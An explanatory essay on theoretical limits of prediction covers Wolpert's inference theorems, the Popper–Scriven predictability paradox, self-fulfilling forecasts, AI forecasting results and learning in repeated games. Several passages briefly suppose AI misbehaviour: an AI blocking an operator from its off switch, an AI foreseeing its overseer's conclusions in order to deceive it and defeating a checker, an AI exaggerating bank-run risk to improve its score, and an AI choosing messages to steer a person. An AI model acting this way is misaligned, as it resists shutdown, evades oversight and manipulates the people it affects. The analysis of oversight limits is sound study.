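A device can sometimes weakly infer a copy of itself. In Wolpert's theory, two devices are copies if they allow the same combinations of setup and answer, though their connections to the rest of the world may differ. In one of his examples, each copy has two setups, and one copy weakly infers the other. In practice, one computer could read the other's screen and report the answer without having worked it out.

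The theorems thus allow a stronger system to predict a weaker one completely. They do not show that a superhuman AI could predict a person, because that depends on the available data and computing time, which Wolpert's definitions leave out.

### How accurate both devices can be

Wolpert also considers devices that are only probably right. He assigns a probability to each history. For each question about a fact, he takes the setup that does best and subtracts the chance of a wrong answer from the chance of a right one. The average over all the questions is the device's accuracy, ε, so the average chance of a right answer is (1 + ε)/2. An accuracy of 1 means the device is always right, and for a yes-or-no fact, 0 means it does no better than a coin toss.

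Suppose that Alice and Bob each have two setups and that the choice of one is statistically independent of the choice of the other. Let α be the probability of Alice's first setup and β that of Bob's. Wolpert states the bound on their accuracies as a maximum over sixteen cases, which simplifies to

ε_A × ε_B ≤ max(α, 1 − α) × max(β, 1 − β).

If all the setups have probability 1/2, the product is at most 1/4. Both devices can then have an accuracy of 1/2, which means each is right 75% of the time.

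This figure follows from the Alice and Bob table. Suppose a fair coin is tossed for each device to decide whether it is asked "Will the other answer yes?" or "Will the other answer no?" If both get the first question, both are right when their answers match, and if both get the second, both are right when their answers differ. In the two mixed cases, exactly one of them is right. The average number of right answers per round is therefore at most (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5 out of 2. The devices can share these equally, at 75% each, or one can always be right while the other does no better than chance.

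The bound is higher when the odds are uneven. If α and β are both 0.1, it rises to 0.81, and each device can be right 95% of the time, averaged over the two questions. The limit can almost disappear if the setups are correlated. Wolpert's 2017 paper constructs two devices for which every combination of setups is possible, but the conflicting combinations are so rare that both accuracies can be arbitrarily close to 1. How accurately two devices can predict each other therefore depends on how often they face conflicting questions.

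### Control without prediction

Wolpert extends the theory to devices that control something. In his definition, a device controls a fact if it can force the fact to take any of its possible values and can correctly answer questions about the result. For example, a heating system controls whether a room is warm if it can make the room warm or cold and its display correctly shows which.

Control in this sense implies weak inference, so the same limits apply. No device can control its own conclusion, and two devices with independent setups cannot control each other's.

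Dropping the requirement of a correct report leaves "semi-control", which two independent devices can have over each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each answer with a lamp, and each holds the switch to the other's lamp. Each can then force the other's answer, in any combination. Wolpert thinks semi-control falls short of what people mean by control, because the device may not know what it has brought about.

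Cutting the power to an AI is enough for some purposes, and Wolpert's impossibility results do not apply to an operator who does this. The AI might still prevent the operator from reaching the switch.

### Why a system cannot fully measure its own state

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved another limit on self-knowledge: an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This limit does not involve contrary answers, and it holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance.

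*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, in the classical case, an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of the system's states because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. Suppose a system has n + 1 bits and the observer consists of n of them. The observer's memory can hold 2ⁿ different records, but the whole system has 2ⁿ⁺¹ states. At least two states of the whole must therefore leave the same record, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

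A program can still contain its own complete text, as Kleene's theorem shows. The text is fixed and may be short, while the state is everything in memory at a given moment, including the record itself. A system can also measure part of its state, such as its temperature or the contents of one file. If many of the possible states never occur, a compressed record may be enough to identify the actual one. An outside observer with more memory faces no such limit in the classical case. The limit means that an AI cannot hold a complete record of its own state for every state it could be in, but it can answer most useful questions about itself without one.

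### What the definitions demand and what they let through

Wolpert's theorems are unusually general. They hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for computers that could solve the halting problem. But their definition of inference requires a guarantee that the device will correctly answer both a question and its negation.

The difficulty disappears without the negation. Either answer to "Will you answer yes?" is correct. If Alice and Bob each have to say whether the other will answer yes, both can say yes and be right. The proofs require that someone can also ask about "no". They also require the device to answer, because a forecaster who may reply "don't know" can always avoid saying anything false.

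The theorems also guarantee only a small number of failures. Suppose that Alice infers Bob, their setups are independent, and their answers are neither always the same nor always opposite. Wolpert proves that there are then at least three different yes-or-no facts that Bob cannot infer. Bob might infer every other fact that anyone cares about. Wolpert rejects a broader claim by the physicist Donald MacKay, that a prediction about a person cannot allow for the effect of the person learning it.

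A more serious objection is that the definition counts a mere recording as inference. Suppose a camera photographs a chessboard at noon, and the fact to be inferred is whether White can force a win from that position. The camera has a switch with two settings, "win" and "no win". The setup is the setting of the switch, and the conclusion is yes if that setting is correct for the photographed position and no if it isn't. The definition allows this because the conclusion can be any function of the history that takes both values. The camera then weakly infers whether White can win, although it can't analyse chess. The conclusion is defined using the correct answer, and nobody has to work that answer out.

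The impossibility theorems hold despite this objection. Wolpert presents weak inference as a necessary condition for knowledge, and he acknowledges that a device can meet it by being right by accident. If no device can meet this condition, none can meet a stricter one. A definition that excluded the camera would cover fewer devices, and the theorems would still hold for all of them.

The objection does weaken the positive results. When Wolpert proves that a device infers a given fact or another device, that device may be no more a predictor than the camera. The definition would also be a poor test of what an AI knows about its users, since any AI that stored enough raw data would pass.

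### A quantum experiment designed to defeat its predictor

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, August 2026) gives a design for a self-defeating arrangement in a laboratory, which Wolpert's proofs do not provide. The paper starts from the observation that controllers for quantum hardware increasingly run analysis software during an experiment and use the results to adjust the experiment.

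In the design, a single photon enters an interferometer, a device that splits its path in two and then recombines the paths. A phase setting of 0 or π determines which of two detectors clicks. During the run:

1. The controller gives the predictor a complete description of the experiment, including the controller itself.
2. The predictor forecasts which detector will click, before a fixed deadline.
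3. The controller sets the phase so that the other detector clicks.

The light path must be long enough for all of this to happen before the photon reaches the phase shifter. Wani and colleagues propose the experiment and estimate its error rate, but they do not report having run it. The argument does not depend on quantum mechanics, and ordinary electronics could do the same with a lamp.

Wani and colleagues argue that a predictor cannot avoid being wrong by using random numbers, because the controller reads the forecast it produces and does the opposite. This is true of that forecast, but an outsider who ran the same random predictor separately could get a different forecast, which would be correct.

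Wani and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call a "Gödel-safe" architecture. It blocks any path by which the software's analysis of the current experiment's description could influence a setting that can affect the predicted result in the same run. The controller can still react to sensor readings, and engineers can store the forecast or use it to plan later runs. But the controller cannot use an analysis of its own program to improve the current run. They say existing systems for real-time quantum error correction already satisfy this condition because their decoders process measurements and never analyze their own program code.

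The remedy removes one cause of failure but does not make a predictor accurate. Wani and colleagues stress that the limit concerns only the worst case. Blocking the path may be harder for AI than in a quantum controller, because a capable target that never receives the forecast might still work it out, especially if it is a copy of the predictor.

### Two equal AIs, and an overseer

Suppose two AIs of equal ability try to predict each other's answers. The theorem shows that if someone can set them up independently, at least one of them is not guaranteed to be right. It does not assume that the two are equal, and the result would be the same for an AI and a pocket calculator. Reading it as a special limit on equals is an interpretation, which relies on the further idea that neither AI has an advantage that would decide which one predicts the other. For exact copies with a finite number of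 setups, a stronger theorem shows that neither can work out the other's answer to every possible input. Neither result prevents two AIs from learning to predict each other correctly most of the time.

The theorem allows an overseer to infer an AI or the AI to infer the overseer, but not both. Observation counts as inference, so the overseer can infer the AI's answer by waiting for it and reading it. If the overseer can do this reliably and the setups are independent, the AI is not guaranteed to foresee the overseer's own conclusion. It may still foresee that conclusion most of the time, which could be enough for an AI that wants to deceive its overseer.

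Judging whether an answer is correct is harder than reading it, and Wolpert proves that for every checker there is a device it always misjudges. That device gives a wrong answer whenever the checker's verdict is "correct" and a right answer whenever the verdict is "incorrect". Wolpert's definitions ignore time, so the proof does not show how the device could obtain the verdict.

In practice, the device would need to receive the verdict or work it out before answering. An overseer can withhold the verdict until the answer is final, and can make the verdict harder to work out by waiting until then to choose the tests at random. An AI with unlimited computing power could still calculate how likely each verdict was, but its answer could not depend on tests that nobody had yet chosen.

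## Predicting people who may learn of the prediction

A person who hears a prediction about their own behaviour can deliberately make it false, as Wani and colleagues designed their quantum controller to do. For example, someone told that they will order the fish can order the soup instead. In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers and scientists argued that human behaviour therefore cannot be completely predictable, even in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one moment fix everything that happens later. If they are right, this limit applies to a superhuman AI as well as to a psychologist.

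### Porridge or prunes

The philosopher Karl Popper started the debate in 1950 with three arguments that a physical machine cannot predict all of its own future. Rummens and Cuypers review them in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009). In two of them, the machine lacks information about itself, either because it cannot describe its own act of describing or because it cannot store enough. In the third, Popper uses Gödel's theorem to argue that the machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could reject such questions and print an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict.

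Popper also considered a target that knows about its predictor. The target's behaviour then depends on what the predictor does, as Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Popper concluded that the two form a single system, so the predictor would have to predict itself.

Donald MacKay credited Popper with the basic point and developed it in papers from 1960 onwards. *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* gives a short version, in which a super-observer who knows every detail of your brain writes down whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. If you read the note, your brain is no longer in the state on which the observer based the prediction. The observer could try to allow for the note's effect, but would then have to allow for the effect of that change, and so on without end. MacKay concluded that nobody can give you an infallible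 prediction of a voluntary act, although a prediction that you will sneeze may still hold after you hear it.

The breakfast example shows why Wolpert rejected MacKay's argument. There are only two possible notes, so the observer can work out how you would react to each and then check whether either would come true. The answer depends on the person:

| Diner | After reading "porridge" | After reading "prunes" | Notes that come true |
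|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | prunes | porridge | neither |
| Agreeable | porridge | prunes | both |
| Set on porridge | porridge | porridge | "porridge" |

The observer never faces an endless regress, and fails only with the contrary diner. The same reply works against Popper's step from two systems to one. If the target learns only one word about the predictor, the predictor has to allow for the effect of that word, but not for everything else going on inside itself.

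### An avoider who works out the prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) strengthened the argument by removing the assumption that the prediction is announced. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, he gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and rejects the application. The driver can infer from the rejection, without being told, that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result.

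Scriven's formal version assumes that the person is free to choose among at least two options, wants above all to falsify the prediction, and knows what information the predictor has, with enough time to work out what it implies. If the information implied that the person would choose option A, the person would work this out and choose B. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven considered this stronger than the familiar fact that some predictions must be kept secret, because here the predictor cannot make a true prediction even in private.

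Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in this argument. The argument requires both the predictor and the avoider to finish their calculations. If the predictor doesn't finish, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and if the avoider doesn't finish, it never learns what to avoid. But each is calculating what the other will do, so the work each needs depends on how much work the other does. Scriven assumed that both can finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

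The premise can fail if, for example, each party can finish only by simulating every step the other takes, plus at least one step of its own. Each then needs more steps than the other, so at most one can finish. If the predictor finishes, the avoider runs out of time and the prediction comes true. If the avoider can run for more steps than the predictor, the predictor has to guess.

Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some possible avoider who defeats it, but they deny that any single avoider defeats every predictor. Scriven needed that second claim to call the behaviour unpredictable in principle. The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it does in the halting theorem. Scriven's argument still fails if the avoider has unlimited time, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true.

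This reply matters a great deal for a person facing a much more capable AI. The person has less computing power and probably doesn't know what data the AI has, so Scriven's third condition fails too. Scriven allowed that a predictor can succeed if it has data the avoider doesn't know about.

### Knowing the answer without being able to announce it

Rummens and Cuypers reduce the paradox to an equation like Wolpert's. Let P be the printed prediction, either 0 or 1. If the target reads it and always does the opposite, the prediction is correct only if

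P = 1 − P,

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

They distinguish a predictor that is part of the world from an observer outside it. In a deterministic world, the laws and the initial state fix both the printed prediction and the action, and nothing guarantees that the two match. An outside observer's prediction is not an event in the world, so it can always match the action. Scriven was therefore wrong to conclude that the information implies no true prediction. It does imply one, but the predictor cannot print it without making it false.

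Suppose the predictor always prints 0 when it finds no solution. Rummens and Cuypers point out that everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that it will print 0 and the target will do 1. If the predictor could also make a second prediction, hidden from the target, that prediction would be correct.

Rummens and Cuypers also reject Lewis and Richardson's view that the paradox depends on speed. They require the predictor to reveal its prediction at a fixed time, early enough for the target to react, so even infinite speed doesn't help. But this changes the problem, because their result covers predictors that must reveal their predictions, while Lewis and Richardson's reply covers targets that have to work out the prediction themselves.

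Even simple electronics can do the opposite of a forecast, so the target doesn't need free will. Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that the prediction fails because it is one of the causes of the event, and that a predictor avoids this by keeping its prediction to itself. Ismael notes that this interference hardly matters when someone forecasts the tides in New Zealand or the winner of an Oscar, but is common in elections and stock markets. Syrakos also thinks the paradox shows less than it seems to, arguing in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that nobody can predict an event while acting to disprove the prediction.

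Ismael adds a separate limit from physics, which applies even to predictions kept secret. To be certain what will happen here tomorrow, a predictor would need to know about everything close enough to affect it by then, including anything up to one light-day away. But nothing travels faster than light, so information about what is happening there now cannot have arrived yet. No predictor inside the world, however intelligent, can therefore be completely certain about the future. This limit hardly affects forecasts of what someone will have for breakfast, because such distant events rarely change that.

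### When a published forecast comes true

The equation P = 1 − P has the solution P = ½, but a yes-or-no forecast cannot take that value. Forecasts of prices and vote shares can take any value in a range. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used this fact to show that forecasters can account for the effect of making a forecast public. Herbert Simon proved a similar result about election polls that year.

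Let f(p) be the share of the vote a candidate receives after a pollster announces a share of p. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. Since no vote share can be below 0 or above 1, f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If people's reaction to the forecast is continuous, so that f has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and announcing that p gives a correct forecast. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer gives the same result for several quantities at once.

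Suppose some supporters stay at home when their candidate seems to be doing well, so that

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.3p.

Setting f(p) equal to p gives p = 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. If the pollster announces 46%, the candidate gets 46%. A pollster who announced 60% would see a vote of 42%. Announcing 42% to allow for that reaction would produce 47.4%, and further corrections would give 45.8%, 46.3% and so on. This is MacKay's regress, but here it converges on the right answer. It doesn't always do so. If the vote were 1 − p, a pollster who started at 60% would alternate between 60% and 40% forever, although announcing 50% would have been correct. Solving the equation is therefore safer than making repeated corrections.

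No yes-or-no forecast is a fixed point for someone who always does the opposite, because their behaviour jumps from one option to the other. Statistical forecasts are harder for a contrary person to defeat, although Scriven thought they were just as easy. If a person who is forecast to choose from the first half of a list r% of the time instead does so (100 − r)% of the time, a forecast of 50% is still correct. To defeat every forecast, the person needs a reaction with a jump, such as always choosing from the first half after a forecast of 50% or less, and never after a higher one.

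A public forecast is usually easier to get right for a crowd than for a contrary individual. Each voter either votes for a candidate or doesn't, but one vote in a million barely changes the total. Unless many voters switch at the same forecast, the total changes almost smoothly as the forecast changes, so some forecast will be right to within a tiny error.

Finding that forecast can still be difficult. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the election example, suppose only half as many supporters react, so that the vote is 0.6 − 0.15p. If the pollster announces 46%, the vote is 53%, so in a two-candidate race the pollster has named the wrong winner. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability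 of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model is less demanding. It includes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. It also includes "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one is not.

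When people follow a forecast, there may be several fixed points. "There will be a run on this bank" and "there will be no run" could each come true once announced. The forecaster then partly decides what happens by choosing which forecast to publish.

Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers rules that reward a forecaster for reporting its true beliefs when the forecast has no effect on the event. If the forecast has an effect, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable. Suppose announcing a probability p of a bank run makes the actual probability 0.3 + 0.6p. Only a forecast of 75% matches the resulting probability. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome,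 counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Announcing 75% gives an average penalty of about 0.19. Announcing 100% raises the actual probability to 90% and lowers the average penalty to 0.10. An AI trained to minimise this penalty would learn to exaggerate the danger, and would cause more bank runs.

### Predictions that the target never learns

MacKay conceded that if the brain is deterministic, a super-observer could correctly forecast a person's choice, "as long as he kept quiet about it". *Self-Prediction*, an encyclopedia article, suggests putting the predictor in a dungeon or on a distant planet, so that it cannot tell the person in time. An AI can instead compute a forecast on a server and show it to nobody. If the person cannot work out the forecast either, the paradox of predictability does not apply. The paradox therefore gives no reason to think that a superhuman AI would be unable to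 predict people.

Acting on a secret forecast may reveal it, as the insurance agent's refusal did. But an AI that can work out how someone would react to each possible message may not need secrecy, because it could send the message whose effect it prefers. For example, a note that says "porridge" can lead the contrary diner, who wants to prove the note wrong, to eat prunes.

A person who wants to be unpredictable can use chance instead. Scriven recommends choosing with a quantum randomiser, whose results nobody can foresee on the standard account of quantum theory. With n equally likely options, no predictor can expect to be right more often than one time in n, whether or not it announces its forecast. This limits even a superhuman AI, but only for choices that people are willing to leave to chance, and few people would choose a career or a surgeon that way.

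### Chaos and missing data

Chaotic systems are also hard to predict in secret. In such a system, a small error in measuring the present state grows exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with error e stays within a tolerable error E for

t = d × log₂(E/e) days.

A measurement a thousand times more precise adds d × log₂ 1000 to this, which is about ten doubling times, or about 20 days if the doubling time is two days. A millionfold improvement would add only about 40 days. Faster computers don't help once the calculation is accurate enough, because the missing information is about the starting state.

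Popper used a related argument against Laplace. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, agreed that nobody can say how precisely we must know the present to forecast the future to a given accuracy. That is too strong as a general claim, because the formula gives an approximate answer for a system with a known doubling time, although the required precision soon becomes unattainable as the forecast reaches further ahead.

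The mathematics holds for systems whose errors grow in this way, but it does not show how much of human life behaves this way. A chance meeting can change the course of a life, and forecasting it years ahead might require impossibly precise data. Habits and timetables, however, reduce the effect of small disruptions. Someone who misses one bus usually takes the next and arrives at the same office. Chaos can also make details unpredictable while leaving averages stable, so a forecaster may estimate the number of car accidents next year well without being able to say who will have one.

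Incomplete data are a more ordinary problem. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how this affects prediction. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld some of the answers to score the predictions.

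The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Even at 20%, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every family. Complex machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The challenge took place before today's language models existed, so it doesn't show what current AI can do with the same data. But better methods cannot recover facts that the surveys never recorded, or predict every event between the ages of 9 and 15. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* and identified both as sources of error.

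### How well AI predicts choices and events

Predicting a person's next choice in an experiment is easier than predicting how their life will turn out. Binz, Akata, Bethge and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people whose data it had not seen, Centaur beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared. On average, it gave about 64% probability to the choice the person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models (geometric means, calculated from the reported scores). Its predictions were still far from certain, even though it had the person's earlier choices in the same experiment and most tasks offered only a few options.

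Studies of how well AI can imitate particular people have had mixed results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model reproduced their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. The retest is a useful benchmark because people's inconsistency limits how well anyone could predict them. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions of people from detailed earlier surveys and tested them in 19 new studies. The results were much weaker, with an average correlation of only about 0.2 between simulated and real answers across 164 outcomes. Many survey answers reflect stable opinions, while responses to a new experiment may depend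 on things that no earlier question covered. Both studies used models that are now old, so newer ones may do better.

AI has improved faster at forecasting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The spring round was similarly close, but a year before it the professionals had led by 20 points. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before.

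The gap between AI and the best human forecasters has therefore nearly closed, and no theorem suggests AI must stop at the human level. We don't know how far it can go beyond that, because a tie shows only that the two teams are about equally good, and both may be missing much that better data would reveal. When predicting individuals' lives, the amount of data may matter more than the model. An AI assistant that has read someone's messages for years has far more information about them than the Fragile Families surveys recorded about any child, but the published experiments have not measured how much better it could predict that person's life.

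## Equals predicting one another in games

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each place a coin heads up or tails up at the same time. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each player therefore benefits from predicting the other and from being hard to predict.

Two perfect predictors cannot play this game against each other, because Alice would always make the coins match and Bob would always make them differ. Wolpert's theorem on two devices relies on the same conflict, but in this game it comes from the players' own aims, so nobody has to create it by asking conflicting questions, as in the theorem.

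The conflict disappears if the players predict probabilities instead of moves. If both toss their coins, each can know that the other will show heads half the time, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This makes their strategies a Nash equilibrium, the only one in matching pennies.

### The grain of truth problem

Now suppose Alice and Bob play every day and start out knowing nothing about each other. A strategy is a rule that takes all the moves so far and gives the next move, or the probability of each move. Alice starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy Bob might be using, and she updates it by Bayes' rule as she watches him play. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that she will come to predict Bob accurately if her prior gives his actual strategy some probability above zero, which they call a "grain of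 truth".

The reason is easiest to see when Bob's strategy doesn't involve chance. Let w be the prior probability of his actual strategy, and let pₜ be the probability Alice gives on day t to the move he then makes. Multiplying these forecasts gives the probability she assigned at the start to Bob's whole sequence of moves. His actual strategy alone contributes w to that probability, so

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≥ w.

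If w is one in a million, Alice can give Bob's move a probability of 50% or less on at most 19 days, however long they play, because a twentieth such day would take the product below one in a million.

If both players have a grain of truth and always choose best responses to their beliefs, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. *Belief Learning*, a short survey of this research, adds that players learn to predict only what happens. A player can stay wrong forever about how the opponent would react to a move the player never makes.

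A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because each player's best strategy depends on what that player believes about the other. The grain of truth problem is to find a wide class of strategies such that, if each player believes the other's strategy is in the class, each player's best response is also in the class.

Narrow classes of strategies are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kalai and Lehrer considered strategies for the repeated game that cooperate until some chosen day and defect from then on, or start defecting earlier if the other player does. If Alice is sure that Bob is using one of these, her only real decision is when to start defecting, so her best response is another strategy in the same class, though the class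 was tailored to this one game.

### Strategies with an evil twin

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that players can fail to learn to predict each other when they consider wider classes of strategies. In one example, Alice wants their coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. Each gives some probability to the other playing heads every day, playing tails every day or tossing a coin every day, and to nothing else. Suppose both play heads on the first day. Bob then switches to tails for good, while Alice stays with heads. After the second day, Alice has seen both heads and tails, so she concludes that Bob is tossing his coin. Every move now looks equally good to her, and she may keep playing heads and lose every day. She never learns to expect tails, because her prior gave no probability to "heads once, then always tails".

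Adding more strategies to the class does not solve the problem. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that in many games no beliefs can meet all of these conditions:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the class, each learns to predict the other.
- Diversity: if a strategy is in the class, so are simple variations on it, such as the same rule with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that uses chance, the class also has a version that doesn't.
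- Consistency: the class contains a best response to each player's beliefs, or something very close to one.

The theorem applies to matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however much the players care about the future. If the players are impatient, it applies to every game in which neither player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always best in a single round.

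The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". If Alice's strategy doesn't use chance, Bob could follow the same rule to work out her next move and then play the opposite, which takes hardly any more computation than the rule itself. By diversity, Alice's class of possible opponents includes this twin. If Bob were the twin, Alice would lose every day, and by learnability she would come to foresee this. She could then do better by tossing a coin. Her original strategy therefore fails in a situation she considers possible, so it is not a best response to her beliefs. A strategy that uses chance can be a best response only if every chance-free version of it is one too, and the class contains at least one such version, which the same argument rules out.

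For example, if each player assumes the other remembers only the last ten days, each player's best response requires remembering more than ten days, so both end up using strategies their opponent had ruled out.

This limits what open-minded beliefs can guarantee, but it doesn't show that equals never learn to predict each other. *Belief Learning* points out that some players whose beliefs are inconsistent in this sense still reach an equilibrium. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only each other's optimal strategies, not every strategy in the class. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in an important group of games that includes coordination games, where both players want to make compatible choices.

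### Opponents whose preferences are private

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved a different impossibility result without making assumptions about the players' priors or how they learn. In their example, Alice and Bob play matching pennies for snacks. If both coins show heads, Bob buys Alice an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If the coins differ, Alice buys Bob a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

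Suppose first that the players care only about today's round, and that both are good predictors:

1. If Alice were sure to play heads, Bob would foresee it and be sure to play tails. Alice would foresee that and switch to tails, and so on. No pair of certain moves is stable, so at least one player must be choosing by chance.
2. A perfectly rational player chooses by chance only when both moves have exactly the same expected value. If heads is better by a millionth of a penny, the player must choose heads.
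3. Let p be Bob's forecast that Alice will play heads, and let u be the value he puts on each outcome. He is indifferent only if p·u(buy ice cream) + (1 − p)·u(eat chips) = p·u(drink coke) + (1 − p)·u(buy milkshake).
4. Bob's forecast depends only on the moves so far, and there are finitely many possible histories on any given day. His tastes could have any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero.

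The full theorem applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires the players to choose randomly among all their actions. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, then with probability 1 at least one player's forecasts never become accurate on average, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. The theorem also covers players who plan ahead, which requires a much longer proof.

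The second step is the weak point because, as *Belief Learning* notes, the conclusion depends on players optimising exactly. A player who will accept a tiny loss can choose randomly when the two moves are nearly equal in value, and an opponent can then learn the probabilities. Nachbar's 2005 theorem is more robust here because it allows for near-optimal play.

Foster and Young's standard for a good forecast is also demanding. If Bob is certain to play heads today and Alice gives heads a probability of 50%, they count her forecast as badly wrong. But if Bob plays heads on half of all days, her forecasts are still calibrated. In matching pennies, players achieve this calibration by forecasting only from the opponent's past frequencies, a method called fictitious play. Their forecasts and the long-run frequencies both approach 50%, although neither player chooses at random. In some games with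 more than two actions, however, fictitious play never settles down. Nachbar describes cases in which the moves follow cycles that are obvious to an outside observer but never noticed by the players.

### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

If Alice's program simulates Bob's to find out what it will do, and Bob's simulates Alice's, neither simulation ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this regress with an imaginary device that both programs can consult. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, on a given input, will output heads with a probability above p. The program in question may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. The oracle follows these rules:

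- If the probability of heads is above p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability of heads is below p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. By a diagonal argument, an oracle that had to give a definite answer would always be wrong. If the oracle can instead answer yes with some probability q, the program outputs heads with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make the probability of heads 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make the probability of heads 1. The oracle must therefore answer at random with q = ½, which its rules allow, and the program outputs heads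 half the time.

Matching pennies works the same way. Alice's program asks whether Bob's is more likely than not to play heads, and copies the answer. Bob's program asks the same about Alice's and does the opposite. Let a and b be the probabilities that Alice and Bob play heads:

- If b > ½, Alice always plays heads. Bob then always plays tails, so b = 0, which is a contradiction.
- If b < ½, Alice always plays tails. Bob then always plays heads, so b = 1, which is also a contradiction.
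- So b = ½, and the same reasoning for Bob's program gives a = ½.

Each program can now predict the other's probabilities exactly, but not its next move. If Alice valued matching heads twice as much as matching tails, she would prefer heads whenever b was above ⅓. The same argument would then give b = ⅓, while a would stay at ½.

*Reflective Oracles* proves that an oracle of this kind exists for all programs at once. The oracle does not solve the halting problem, however. If a program has some chance of running forever without any output, the oracle assigns that probability to heads, to tails or partly to each, so nobody can tell from its answers that the program never stops.

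### A class wide enough for equals

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to repeated interaction in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). The class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. It also contains the players' best responses:

1. By asking whether a probability is above ½, then above ¼ or ¾, and so on, a program can find any other strategy's probabilities as precisely as it likes.
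2. A program can therefore average over all the strategies in the class, weighted by a prior, and estimate the long-run value V of each of its own moves.
3. Estimates alone cannot show whether two moves are exactly tied. The program instead asks the oracle about a machine that outputs the first move with probability ½ + (V₁ − V₂)/2. The oracle's answer shows whether this is above ½, and if the moves are tied, either answer is fine.

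Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that an agent that learns this way has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other such agents "of equal power".

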